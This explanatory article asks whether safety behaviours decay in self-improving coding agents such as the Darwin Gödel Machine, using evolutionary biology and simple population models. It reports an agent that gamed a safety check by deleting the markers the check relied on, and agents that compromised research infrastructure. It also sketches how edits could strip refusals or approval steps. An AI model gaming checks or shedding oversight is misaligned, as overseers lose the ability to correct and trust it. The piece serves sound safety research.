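# Do safety behaviours decay when self-improving agents stop being selected for them?

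## How self-improving agents select some behaviours and ignore others

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own weights, memory, tools, workflow or code and keeps the changes. Most such agents today are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text, whose weights are the numbers set by training. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that let the model open files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. Many systems let the agent rewrite the scaffold, and some also retrain the model. One round of change, testing and retention is called a generation.

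Developers give agents safety behaviours, which are actions that limit harm, such as refusing a harmful request, asking before deleting files, checking a tool or reporting an error. They instil these behaviours through training or write them into the agent's prompts and code. A self-improving agent edits the program that contains some of these behaviours, and a test determines which edits are kept. The test usually measures something other than safety, such as how many programming problems the agent solves.

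Evolution by natural selection needs variation (members of a population differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents in those differences) and selection (some differences lead to more offspring than others). A population of programs can evolve this way too, if programs produce altered copies of themselves and the better ones produce more. Selection acts on a trait only to the extent that the trait affects the number of offspring. If it has no effect on that number, selection does nothing to maintain it, and what happens to the trait depends on the random or deliberate changes made to the programs.

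### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with all three ingredients. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes a change and then tests it.

The run starts with one simple coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. This agent is the first entry in an archive of agent versions. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then proposes one improvement as a software ticket. The parent carries out the ticket on a copy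 of its own code, and the modified copy is the child. The system then tests the child on a benchmark.

The main run tested agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, where the agent has to edit a repository so that hidden tests pass. Because testing is expensive, each child first attempted only ten tasks, to check whether it could edit code at all. Those that could attempted fifty more, and the strongest candidates attempted another 140.

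Variation here is the edit, and inheritance is the fact that the child begins as a copy of its parent's code. Selection happens mostly in the draw of parents. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The left-hand factor rewards a high score. The right-hand factor spreads the draws around by marking down agents that have already had many children. Take an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and another that solves 20%, both childless. Their weights are 0.5 and about 0.047, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, and the two are nearly level.

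Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second run, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a human engineer might make. The agents gained an editing tool that replaces a chosen string instead of a whole file, and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has another model pick the best.

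The DGM keeps weak agents in its archive, and they can still become parents. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. Keeping the archive helps the search a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and always built on the latest working version, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%. The archive also matters for safety because if one lineage (an agent version and its descendants) loses a behaviour, older versions that still have it remain in the archive. They will supply few of the later parents if their scores are low, but someone could go back to them.

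### The one ability with a guard

A child agent enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. The system discards the rest, even if they are good at other things, because an agent that cannot edit code cannot modify itself.

This rule removed nearly half of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run before they could reproduce. Only 51.3% of the run's agents, about 41 out of 80, had basic code-editing ability, on which the whole process depends. The others could not show this ability, even though a capable model trying to improve itself had made each edit. Because of the rule, every parent in every generation could edit code.

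That 49% failure rate shows that self-modification can be very destructive without any visible decline in the protected ability. It is not an estimate of how often edits break safety behaviours. Editing depends on many parts of the program working together, and the agents were rebuilding their editing tools, whereas an instruction to ask before deleting files may occupy one line that most edits never touch.

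The ability to edit would have some protection even without the rule, because an agent that cannot edit can waste a turn as a parent but leaves no line of descendants. Most safety behaviours have no such protection. A version that has stopped asking before it deletes files still compiles, edits and solves its benchmark tasks, so it enters the archive on the same terms as a version that asks.

The DGM's designers wrote that if the benchmark misses properties such as safety, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". Their precautions were mostly outside the agent: sandboxes that isolate it from the host computer, strict time limits, monitoring of code changes and an archive that records each agent's ancestry. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. They also suggested adding safety to the evaluation criteria, though in a side experiment with a similar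 criterion, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

A more recent system relied on validity checks and used no task scores in its improvement loop. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a method in which the agent implements several improvements separately, each starting from the same parent. A language model then inspects the results and rebuilds the compatible ones into a single descendant. That descendant replaces the parent if it passes fixed checks: the code must compile and import, keep the required interfaces, and get through a short trial of its tool calls and main flow. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, against 86.7% for the DGM in the same comparison. Performance collapsed when the researchers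 removed the validity checks.

So even where a model reasons carefully about which changes to keep, basic functions needed an explicit guard. Whether a safety behaviour survived in ELITE would depend on the model's judgement during that rebuilding. The model looks for needless complexity, among other things, and might judge an approval step to be needless, or might just as easily recognise its purpose and keep it. Ren and colleagues measured coding performance, which cannot show which would happen.

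### Where a safety behaviour sits

Whether an edit can damage a behaviour depends first on where the behaviour is stored. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides an agent into the model's parameters and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and sorts self-improving systems by which of the two changes. Changes to the weights are slower and more stable, and they carry over to many tasks, while changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to reverse. A safety behaviour in the scaffold should therefore be easier to lose, and to restore, than one in the weights.

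| Place | A safety behaviour that could sit there | Systems that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A trained tendency to refuse to write malware | Systems that retrain their model; not the DGM, ELITE or Hyperagents |
| Prompts | An instruction to ask before deleting files | The DGM, ELITE, Hyperagents, systems that optimise prompts |
| Memory | A note that a certain software package is unsafe | Agents that keep notes between tasks, including some Hyperagents |
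| Tools | A delete command that keeps a backup | The DGM, ELITE, Hyperagents, agents that write their own tools |
| Workflow | A step that waits for a person's approval | The DGM, ELITE, Hyperagents |
| Improvement procedure | A rule against removing the approval step | Hyperagents |

In the DGM the weights are frozen, so the model keeps any refusal it learned in training. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scaffold controls what happens to the model's output. The DGM arrived at a workflow in which the model attempts a task several times and a second model chooses the best attempt. If the task is harmful and the model refuses on four attempts out of five, a selector that looks for a working solution would discard the four refusals as failures and submit the fifth answer. The agent as a whole would then have stopped refusing, even though the weights hadn't changed. This case is hypothetical,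 but the only modification it requires is one that the DGM already made for good reasons.

The bottom row of the table concerns a step that the DGM's agents cannot change, in which o1 reads the logs and writes the ticket. People wrote the prompt for this step. It contains a request for one plan to improve the agent's coding ability and some standing advice, such as to avoid a type of loop that can leave the agent stuck. Because the prompt never changes, the advice reaches every generation. A designer who wanted to protect an approval step could add a line about it to the prompt, and the line would still be there at iteration 80, whether or not the agents followed it.

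Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this fixed point in *Hyperagents* by letting agents inherit and alter the improvement procedure, like everything else in the scaffold. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left, and its job is to change any part of the code.

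The freedom improved results outside programming. In predicting which research papers a conference would accept, test accuracy rose from 0.0 to 0.710. Part of that gain is formatting, because the starting agent failed by not producing answers in the required format. The original DGM, with its prompt tailored to coding, stayed at a median of 0.0. The new procedures also worked on tasks other than those they were developed on. Meta agents from the paper-review and robotics runs could produce much better agents for grading mathematics, where the starting meta agent produced almost no improvement in 50 iterations.

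Safety behaviours can therefore be lost in two ways. A descendant can delete the approval step, or it can delete the rule that told later generations to leave that step alone. The main Hyperagents experiments kept the model's weights, the evaluation and the choice of parents fixed, so a designer could still put a safeguard in one of those. But designers choose which parts stay fixed, and a preliminary experiment also let agents modify how parents were chosen.

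### Relaxed and reversed selection

Biologists speak of relaxed selection when a source of selection that used to maintain a trait has weakened or gone. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests for malware by rewarding refusals. Someone then builds a coding agent around the model and lets it improve itself on a benchmark of ordinary software problems. None of the problems contains a harmful request, so refusal is no longer rewarded, and a version that would refuse such a request gets the same score and the same number of children as one that would comply.

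Reversed selection means that selection now works against the trait. For example, an agent may have a habit of asking a person before making a risky change. In the DGM's tests, the agent receives one prompt at the start and works under a time limit. If it paused for approval, it would get no answer and might submit nothing, so a habit that made it useful to work with would lower its score.

The DGM's parent-selection formula shows roughly how much such a loss can reduce an agent's number of descendants. If pausing lowers an agent's score from 50% to 45%, its selection weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. It then becomes a parent about 24% less often than a version that does not pause and has the same number of children. The five-point drop is invented, but the rest of the calculation uses the DGM's own settings.

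Which of these applies depends on both the behaviour and the test, so calling a behaviour "unselected" means little without specifying the test. For example, asking for approval would be under relaxed selection in a benchmark where no task called for it, but under positive selection in a test that deducted marks for unapproved deletions.

### How much people still steer

The DGM ran without human approval of individual changes. The laboratories that build the strongest models were not working that way in late 2026. Their staff are another source of selection, because they can reject a version if they notice that it lacks a safeguard.

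OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the summer, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

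The trend is still fairly clear. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which leaves less human attention for each agent action. In an interview in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is slightly at odds with the October finding, but the term there covered AI systems that help scientists to design, train and debug successors, so people were still involved.

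### The question in exact form

There is no single answer to whether safety behaviours decay. The share of surviving agents that still show a behaviour when a situation calls for it depends on the behaviour, the selection rule and the number of generations.

Naming the behaviour includes identifying where it is in the agent and which other parts it relies on. The selection rule includes everything that affects which versions have descendants: the benchmark score, any rule for admitting new versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and any person who reviews the changes.

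The DGM's 80 iterations produced 80 agents, but an agent created in the last iteration may be only a few edits away from the original, since any archived version can be its parent. Damage builds up along a line of descent, so an agent's generations should be counted as the edits between it and the original. A run with many iterations may therefore have given a behaviour few chances to break.

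## What happens to traits in living things when selection is removed

Fish that colonise dark caves no longer need their eyes, and bacteria that live for decades on a single sugar no longer need the enzymes for digesting others. For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected such traits to decay slowly. As Julian Huxley put it, "harmful mutations are not weeded out; they accumulate". In *Relaxed selection in the wild* (2009), Lahti, Johnson and colleagues reviewed natural populations and found that traits could also decay quickly, and that selection often contributed to the decay.

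### What remains when one source of selection goes

A change in the environment usually removes one source of selection on a trait and leaves others in place. Lahti and colleagues treat these sources as arrows of different lengths and directions. When one is removed, the trait's future depends on the sum of the rest. This makes prediction harder than in the ordinary case, where a strong new source of selection appears and largely determines the direction of change by itself.

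A trait may still have some benefit after one source of selection for it is removed. One bushcricket species now reproduces without sex and has no mates to listen for, yet it can still hear, perhaps because hearing helps it avoid bats. The trait may also be harmful, for example because building it uses energy, and once the benefit has gone nothing offsets that harm. It may share genes with other traits, so that selection on those traits changes or preserves it too. Neutral processes can also change a trait, regardless of whether the change helps. These include random mutation, chance differences in which individuals leave offspring (genetic drift) and the arrival of outsiders that never had the trait.

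A trait should persist if it still helps the organism more than it harms it. If it does more harm than good, it should shrink, but it may remain as a vestige if losing the last part would do more harm than keeping it. If the trait neither helps nor harms the organism, the neutral processes determine what happens to it.

The arrival of outsiders can make a trait seem to decay faster than it does. *Limnodrilus* worms at one polluted site had become resistant to cadmium, but their resistance fell steeply within 9 to 18 generations of the clean-up. The clean-up also shrank the worm population, and non-resistant worms probably moved in from the surrounding area, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from selection among the original worms. A lineage of agents could similarly lose a behaviour by importing a component from an agent that never had it.

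### Fitness curves and the speed of decay

Selection on a trait can be drawn as a curve of reproductive success against the strength of the trait. Before the environment changes, the curve is a hump because individuals near the middle reproduce most successfully, and those with much more or much less of the trait are less successful. Lahti and colleagues describe five shapes the curve can take after the change, each of which implies a speed of decay.

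The fitness curve may go completely flat, so that any amount of the trait is as good as any other. The trait should then decay gradually and slowly, because only neutral processes act on it.

More often, perhaps, the curve flattens on one side only, so that having less of the trait does no harm but having more still does. On an island without predators, an animal that never flees loses nothing, but one that flees more readily than its ancestors wastes energy. Decay should again be slow, though mutation can now freely push the trait only downward. The curve for refusal probably has this shape on a benchmark of harmless programming problems, since an agent that refused more readily would eventually turn down ordinary tasks.

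Selection may also weaken but still favour the same version of a trait, for instance because the trait shares genes with something the organism still needs. Decay should be slowest in this case, and may never happen. If the trait itself reduces the organism's fitness, however, selection will favour any mutation that breaks the genetic link between the two.

Removing one source of selection can also change the best value of a trait. Some plants produce seeds without sex but still need pollen to start the seed's food store. Because pollen no longer has to fertilise the egg, the best amount to make is smaller. Selection then favours plants that make less pollen, so the trait should decay rapidly.

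The fifth shape combines the others. It has a weaker hump, shifted towards less of the trait, and a flat stretch at the low end, so decay should be rapid at first and then stall. The eyes of the Mexican cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus* may fit this pattern. A developmental signal called sonic hedgehog is stronger in the cave form than in the surface form, which produces more taste buds but also kills the cells of the developing lens. If better taste helps a fish find food in the dark, selection for taste destroys the eyes, whether or not eyes are harmful in themselves. Yet the embryo still begins to build an eye, which then degenerates. This suggests that below a certain size the eye makes almost no difference to the fish.

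Lahti and colleagues thought that field data could not yet test these predicted speeds, because few studies had measured what an unused trait costs or dated when it fell out of use. They were more confident about two other findings. First, most studies that specifically looked for selection against an unused trait had found it. This is a strong result, but it may overstate how common such selection is among unused traits, because biologists presumably look hardest where they already suspect a cost. Second, a trait can disappear in large steps. Several species of wild fruit fly lost a wing spot when changes to only two to seven letters of DNA altered the regulation of a single gene. Neutral decay in the wild can be far slower. In trembling aspens, which can spread for long periods without sex, researchers estimated from counts of viable pollen that sexual fitness fell by between 0.0001 and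 0.001 a year.

### Two routes to the same loss

Biologists call Huxley's process mutation accumulation. Selection doesn't remove a mutation that damages a trait if the damage makes no difference to success in the current environment. The alternative is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation improves one trait and harms another. The mutation spreads because of the improvement, and the harm comes with it, as may have happened with the cavefish.

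How fast a trait decays through mutation accumulation depends on how often changes break it. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, the speed depends on how much the organism can still gain elsewhere and how often those gains happen to damage the trait. For a self-improving agent, mutation accumulation would mean that careless edits gradually erode its safety behaviours, while antagonistic pleiotropy would mean that the same changes that improve its benchmark score also damage those behaviours.

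Experiments can distinguish antagonistic pleiotropy from mutation accumulation by when traits are lost and whether separate populations lose the same ones. A population in a new environment improves quickly at first and more slowly later, so losses from antagonistic pleiotropy should come early, while losses from mutation accumulation should come at a roughly steady rate. Separate populations also tend to evolve some of the same improvements, so antagonistic pleiotropy should cause them to lose some of the same traits, whereas random mutations should damage different traits in different populations.

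Another test uses mutators, lines whose defective DNA repair makes them mutate about a hundred times faster than normal. If unused traits decay through mutation accumulation, mutators should lose many more of them.

In the long run, neutral mutations, which don't affect reproductive success, spread through a whole population at the same rate as they arise in a single genome. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, puts the total mutation rate of one laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* at about one per thousand generations. Even if every mutation were neutral, a lineage would accumulate only about two in 2,000 generations and 20 in 20,000. Most of these would not affect the trait in question, so a widespread early loss needs another explanation.

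None of these tests is decisive. Two populations may improve through different mutations with different side effects, so antagonistic pleiotropy can occur without leaving a parallel pattern. A neutral mutation can also hitchhike, spreading because it is in the same genome as a helpful one. The only sure method is to make each mutation separately and measure its effect.

### Bacteria that changed the verdict

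Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* descended from one ancestor. The bacteria live in flasks in which glucose is the only food the ancestor could use. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, where it grows back over between six and seven generations. They also freeze samples along the way, so they can compare the bacteria directly with their ancestors.

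After 20,000 generations, the bacteria's competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%. Vaughn Cooper and Lenski then tested whether the bacteria had lost abilities they didn't need for growing on glucose. They used a commercial dye test to measure respiration on 95 carbon sources and found that it had dropped on many of them. The drops came early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, and separate populations shared a surprising number of them. The mutators had lost slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and Lenski concluded in 2000 that the main cause was antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that improve one trait harm another.

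Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation*, repeated the test and extended it to 50,000 generations. They saw a similar pattern, but the test also showed a fall in respiration on glucose, even though the bacteria had been getting better at growing on glucose throughout. Nor could the test distinguish a population that had evolved the ability to live on citrate from populations that had not. The evolved cultures had apparently become worse at changing the colour of the dye.

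So Leiby and Marx measured growth instead, mostly on foods where the earlier study had found parallel declines, which should have favoured finding losses. Yet at 20,000 generations, the evolved strains grew faster than the ancestor in 165 combinations of strain and food, and slower in 99. By 50,000 generations, decreases outnumbered increases by 167 to 119. Almost all of the deterioration was in the mutators. Strains with normal mutation rates still showed 80 increases and 52 decreases, which leaves 39 increases and 115 decreases for the mutators. Five of the seven mutator strains had become worse on essentially every alternative food.

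This suggested that mutation accumulation was the main cause of the losses. It was not the only cause, because all the populations had lost the ability to use ribose early on, as expected under antagonistic pleiotropy. Cooper accepted the new growth data and said that both processes had shaped the bacteria's diet, and that the slow mutational decay had taken 25 years to detect.

Leiby and Marx suspected that the mutators carried many slightly unstable proteins, which should hold together better in cooler conditions, so they ran a follow-up test at a lower temperature. At the usual 37°C, the mutators had completely lost the ability to grow in 61 combinations of strain and food. At 30°C, they grew in 35 of these. Strains with normal mutation rates regained growth in only 6 of 23 such combinations. In many cases, then, the mutators still had the machinery for an ability they seemed to have lost.

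The other strains kept, and even improved, abilities that the experiment had not tested in decades, and the reason is less obvious. Some mutations that helped on glucose probably helped with growth in general. Some apparently unused abilities may also have been in use. *E. coli* excretes acetate while it feeds on glucose, and the strongest gain by generation 20,000 was in growth on acetate. A behaviour that no longer seems to be selected for may still be useful in a way that the test's designer has not noticed.

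The experiment is fairly encouraging about how long an unselected trait can survive when nothing selects against it. But these bacteria acquire a mutation only about once in a thousand generations, while an agent that edits its own code changes in every generation. The mutators, whose unselected traits did decay, are the better comparison because they mutate more often.

### Antibiotic resistance in the same lines

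The same bacteria lost some of their resistance to antibiotics by the other route. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019) tested bacteria from all 12 lineages at 2,000 and 50,000 generations against 15 drugs that the lineages had not encountered during the experiment. They recorded the lowest concentration of each drug that stopped growth. Of the 360 comparisons with the ancestor, 201 showed lower resistance, 114 no change and 45 higher resistance.

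The bacteria lost most of their resistance early. By generation 2,000 they were on average almost twice as susceptible as their ancestor. Over the next 48,000 generations, their susceptibility rose by only about another 36%. Lineages that had evolved high mutation rates did not lose significantly more resistance than the rest. Lamrabet and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to side effects of beneficial mutations. Several of the genes that changed repeatedly in the first 2,000 generations help to build the cell wall, which many of these drugs attack.

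Streptomycin resistance was the exception. An ancestor of the strain had acquired strong resistance in the 1960s, when researchers deliberately selected for it, and every evolved clone still had that resistance in full. The resistance almost certainly slowed growth at first. But before Lenski's experiment began and selection for resistance stopped, the bacteria had acquired a second mutation that offset this effect and made losing the resistance harmful.

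The other 14 cases concern a weaker trait, a low natural tolerance that may be a by-product of how the cell works rather than an evolved defence against drugs. The decline is also not universal. Lamrabet and colleagues compare their results with those of Anna Knöppel and co-workers, who kept 52 populations of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* without antibiotics for 500 to 1,000 generations. Resistance fell in 3 of 520 comparisons and rose in 18. The two studies used different strains, growth media and durations, and Lamrabet and colleagues could not say which difference mattered.

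### Swimming and spores

An unused trait can decay because selection works against it or because selection no longer maintains it, depending on the environment. In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave (2008) let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve in uniform cultures with different amounts of food, where the ability to swim went unused. Swimming decayed at a rate that depended on the food supply. When food was scarce, better swimmers were less successful, so selection worked against swimming. When food was plentiful, swimming ability made no difference to success, so only neutral decay remained. Similarly, an agent's extra check before each risky command could have no effect on its score in a test with hours to spare but lower it in one that allows ten minutes.

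The environment also mattered in *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium. In *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis*, Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues (2006) kept populations in two environments and tracked whether they could still grow on a minimal medium. Every population lost this ability. The pattern of loss pointed to selection in one environment, but the researchers could not determine the cause in the other.

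The same species has a trait that more closely resembles a safety behaviour. When food runs out, some of its cells turn into dormant, extremely tough spores. Sporulation is a precaution that takes a lot of energy and does nothing for growth when food is plentiful, so a cell that never ran out of food would be better off without it.

In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) grew four populations in a medium that encourages sporulation and moved a thousandth of each culture to fresh food every 56 hours. Eleven transfers came to about 110 generations. Spore production had dropped by the fourth transfer, after roughly 40 generations, and kept falling. The researchers sequenced five strains with reduced sporulation, and all five had mutations in the signalling chain that starts sporulation. Four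 of these mutations were in the same gene, *kinA*, each at a different position.

A change this rapid and repeated is hard to attribute to chance. Fresh food always arrived before the bacteria had fully starved, and cells that delayed becoming spores could use it sooner. In the terms used here, much of this looks like reversed selection, because forming spores had become a handicap, though Sagarin and colleagues describe it as relaxed selection. The mutants still made some spores, however, and a minority of bacteria with the ancestral genes kept sporulating, in some respects better than before.

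Neutral decay of sporulation would take far longer. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, cite models that predict its loss within about 100 million generations from random damage alone. They then question whether an unused trait is really neutral. Making and reviving a spore takes about 10% of a cell's energy budget. A cell that never sporulates avoids nearly all of that, but it still has to copy the sporulation genes every time it divides. They calculate that deleting about a thousand letters of DNA, the length of a typical gene, saves enough energy for selection to favour the deletion, even though deletions are almost three times rarer than single-letter changes. This is an estimate from energy use and mutation rates, and nobody has observed it happening. It suggests that unused traits may be neutral less often than they seem, at least in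 very large populations, where selection can act on tiny differences.

### Unused functions in digital organisms

The closest case to software agents comes from experiments on computer programs. Ostrowski's *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms* (2005) describes experiments in Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program is a list of instructions that runs on a virtual processor. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, and a program gets extra processor time if it correctly performs a logic operation on numbers it reads in.

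Ostrowski first evolved ten generalist programs in an environment that rewarded nine operations. On average, they could perform 7.3 of the nine. She then started ten populations from each generalist, 100 in all, and rewarded only EQU, an operation that compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. EQU takes at least 19 instructions, and all ten generalists could perform it. Each population held up to 3,600 programs, and copying errors introduced an average of one mutation per ten replications.

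The populations became much better at EQU, and most evolved programs performed it tens or hundreds of times per life cycle. The populations also lost many of their other functions, but only 7 of the 100 lost all of them. The run was long enough for total loss, because when Ostrowski started ten new populations from the ancestor whose descendants had kept the most functions, and removed the reward for EQU as well, all ten lost every function.

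The surviving functions lasted mostly because they shared code with other functions. Ostrowski disabled each ancestor's instructions one at a time and recorded which functions stopped working. In one ancestor, every instruction needed for OR was also needed for EQU, so no single change could break OR without breaking EQU. All ten of its descendant populations kept OR. Functions with several instructions of their own usually disappeared.

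Because Avida records every mutation, Ostrowski could measure the effect of each one that removed a function, which is laborious to do in bacteria. She counted a mutation as antagonistic pleiotropy if it improved success in the EQU-only environment, and as mutation accumulation if it was neutral or harmful. Added up over the ten ancestors, her figures give 470 mutations that permanently removed at least one function. Of these, 167 (36%) were beneficial, compared with 24% of the other mutations in the same lines of descent.

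Beneficial mutations were over-represented among those that destroyed functions, and the excess was statistically significant for seven of the ten ancestors. Ostrowski took this as evidence that antagonistic pleiotropy was an important cause of the losses. But nearly two thirds of the destructive mutations brought no benefit. They spread by drift or by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations, in programs under strong selection to improve at a single task.

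A larger share of the losses was accidental when the mutation rate was higher. Ostrowski repeated the experiment at a tenth of the original rate and at three times the original rate, adjusting the run lengths so that each lineage accumulated about the same number of mutations. From the lowest rate to the highest, the number of beneficial mutations that removed a function fell from 1.92 to 1.38 per population, and the number of non-beneficial ones rose from 2.76 to 3.20. Even the highest rate was 0.3 mutations per replication. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes at least one edit every time it produces a child, though its edits are deliberate and Avida's mutations are random.

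## How fast an unselected behaviour is lost

Suppose every agent in a population asks a person before deleting files, and nothing in the benchmark rewards asking. How long the habit lasts depends mainly on two numbers. The breakage rate, m, is the chance per generation that a change disables the behaviour. The disadvantage, c, is the fraction of its offspring that an agent loses by having the behaviour. If m is 0.01 and c is zero, about 61% of agents still ask after 50 generations and 37% after 100. If m stays at 0.01 but c is 0.03, the figures are about 38% and 7%.

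### The Price equation

Both results follow from the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it by splitting each generation into selection followed by mutation.

Give each agent a number z, which is 1 if it asks before deleting and 0 if it doesn't. The average of z over the population, written z̄, is then the share of agents that ask. Each agent also has a fitness f, the number of offspring it leaves, and f̄ is the average fitness. In the selection step, an agent with twice the average fitness counts twice as much towards the next generation. In the mutation step, some offspring end up with a different z from their parent, because an edit has added or removed the behaviour. Together, the two steps change the average by

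$$\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{\text{sel}}\left[z'-z\right]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if agents that ask leave more offspring than the others, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if asking makes no difference. In the transmission term, z' is the average value among an agent's offspring, and E with the subscript "sel" is an average over parents, weighted by their number of offspring.

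The equation is a form of bookkeeping, so it applies to programs as well as organisms, but Harris builds a different model for AI systems that design their successors.

If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its average, which is never negative. Average fitness could therefore never fall if offspring were exact copies of their parents, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. But the selection term for asking before deleting can be zero or negative, even in generations when the benchmark score is climbing.

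### Breakage alone

If asking has no effect on an agent's number of offspring, the selection term is zero and only transmission remains. A parent that asks has a z of 1, and its offspring average 1 − m. A parent that doesn't ask has offspring that don't ask either, assuming for now that no edit restores the habit. The share of agents that ask therefore shrinks by the same proportion in every generation. If everyone asks at the start, the share after t generations is

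$$p_t=(1-m)^t$$

With m = 0.01, the share falls from 100% to 99% in the first generation and to 98.01% in the second. It reaches about 61% after 50 generations and drops below half after 69.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of security threats. They point out that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation could escape any monitoring that checks one generation at a time, yet it compounds to a 40% loss after 50 generations. They chose the 1% as an illustration and did not measure it.

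Lin and colleagues consider a slightly different kind of loss, in which agents comply less often. The same mathematics applies because z can be any number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of deletions an agent asks about. A population average of 61% could mean that 61% of agents always ask, or that every agent asks 61% of the time. A developer would probably notice the second case sooner, since it would show up in any agent.

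Edits can also restore a behaviour, so its long-run frequency depends on how much more often edits break it than repair it. Suppose an agent that has stopped asking starts again with probability 0.002 per generation, a fifth of the breakage rate. After 100 generations about 42% of agents ask, compared with 37% without repair. In the long run the share settles at one in six, where repairs balance losses. If breakage and repair were equally likely, it would settle at a half.

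Mutations in living things are strongly biased towards damage. Lynch (2021), in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, describes experiments in which researchers breed each generation of a line from only one or two individuals, so selection has little effect. Across many species, growth rate and other components of fitness slowly decline in these lines. Careless edits to an agent are probably biased in the same direction, because there are many more ways to break an approval step than to rebuild one by accident. But unlike a random mutation, a language model that edits code can also restore a missing check on purpose.

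### Adding a cost

Now suppose that asking lowers an agent's number of offspring by a fraction c. An agent that asks has fitness 1 − c, and one that doesn't has fitness 1. If a share p of the population asks, average fitness is 1 − cp. Selection changes the share to p(1 − c)/(1 − cp), and breakage then removes a fraction m of it:

$$p_{t+1}=(1-m)\,\frac{p_t\,(1-c)}{1-c\,p_t}$$

If half the agents in a population ask, with m = 0.01 and c = 0.03, selection reduces that share to 0.485/0.985, or 49.24%, and breakage then reduces it to 48.75%. Repeating this calculation from a starting share of 100% gives the right-hand column below.

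| Generation | Share that ask, no cost | Share that ask, 3% cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% |
| 25 | 78% | 70% |
| 50 | 61% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 7% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.1% |

Selection against asking has almost no effect at first. While every agent asks, selection has no other agents to favour, so the selection term is exactly zero. The term grows as breakage produces agents that don't ask. After about 27 generations, when roughly a third of the population has stopped asking, selection reduces the share of agents that ask by more in each generation than breakage does.

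Early measurements of a self-improving population could be misleading, because when breakage is rare and asking puts an agent at a large disadvantage, the decline is easy to miss at first and then becomes steep. With a breakage rate of m = 0.001 and a disadvantage of c = 0.1, the share of agents that ask is 98% after 10 generations and 94% after 20, but 62% after 40 and 16% after 60. Lin and colleagues warn that degradation can look manageable until it passes a threshold and alignment collapses. A constant disadvantage and a constant breakage rate can produce a similar curve even without a threshold.

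### Chance in small populations

The recursion is for a population so large that luck averages out. But a self-improving system may have only a few dozen agents, and in a population that small, genetic drift (luck in which agents leave descendants) has a large effect.

The online textbook chapter *Genetic Drift and Neutral Diversity*, from LibreTexts, simulates 40 gene variants, none of which affects success, in a population of 50 organisms. Each variant starts at a frequency of 30%. Some become more common and some rarer, and eventually each one either takes over or disappears. The average frequency across the simulations doesn't change.

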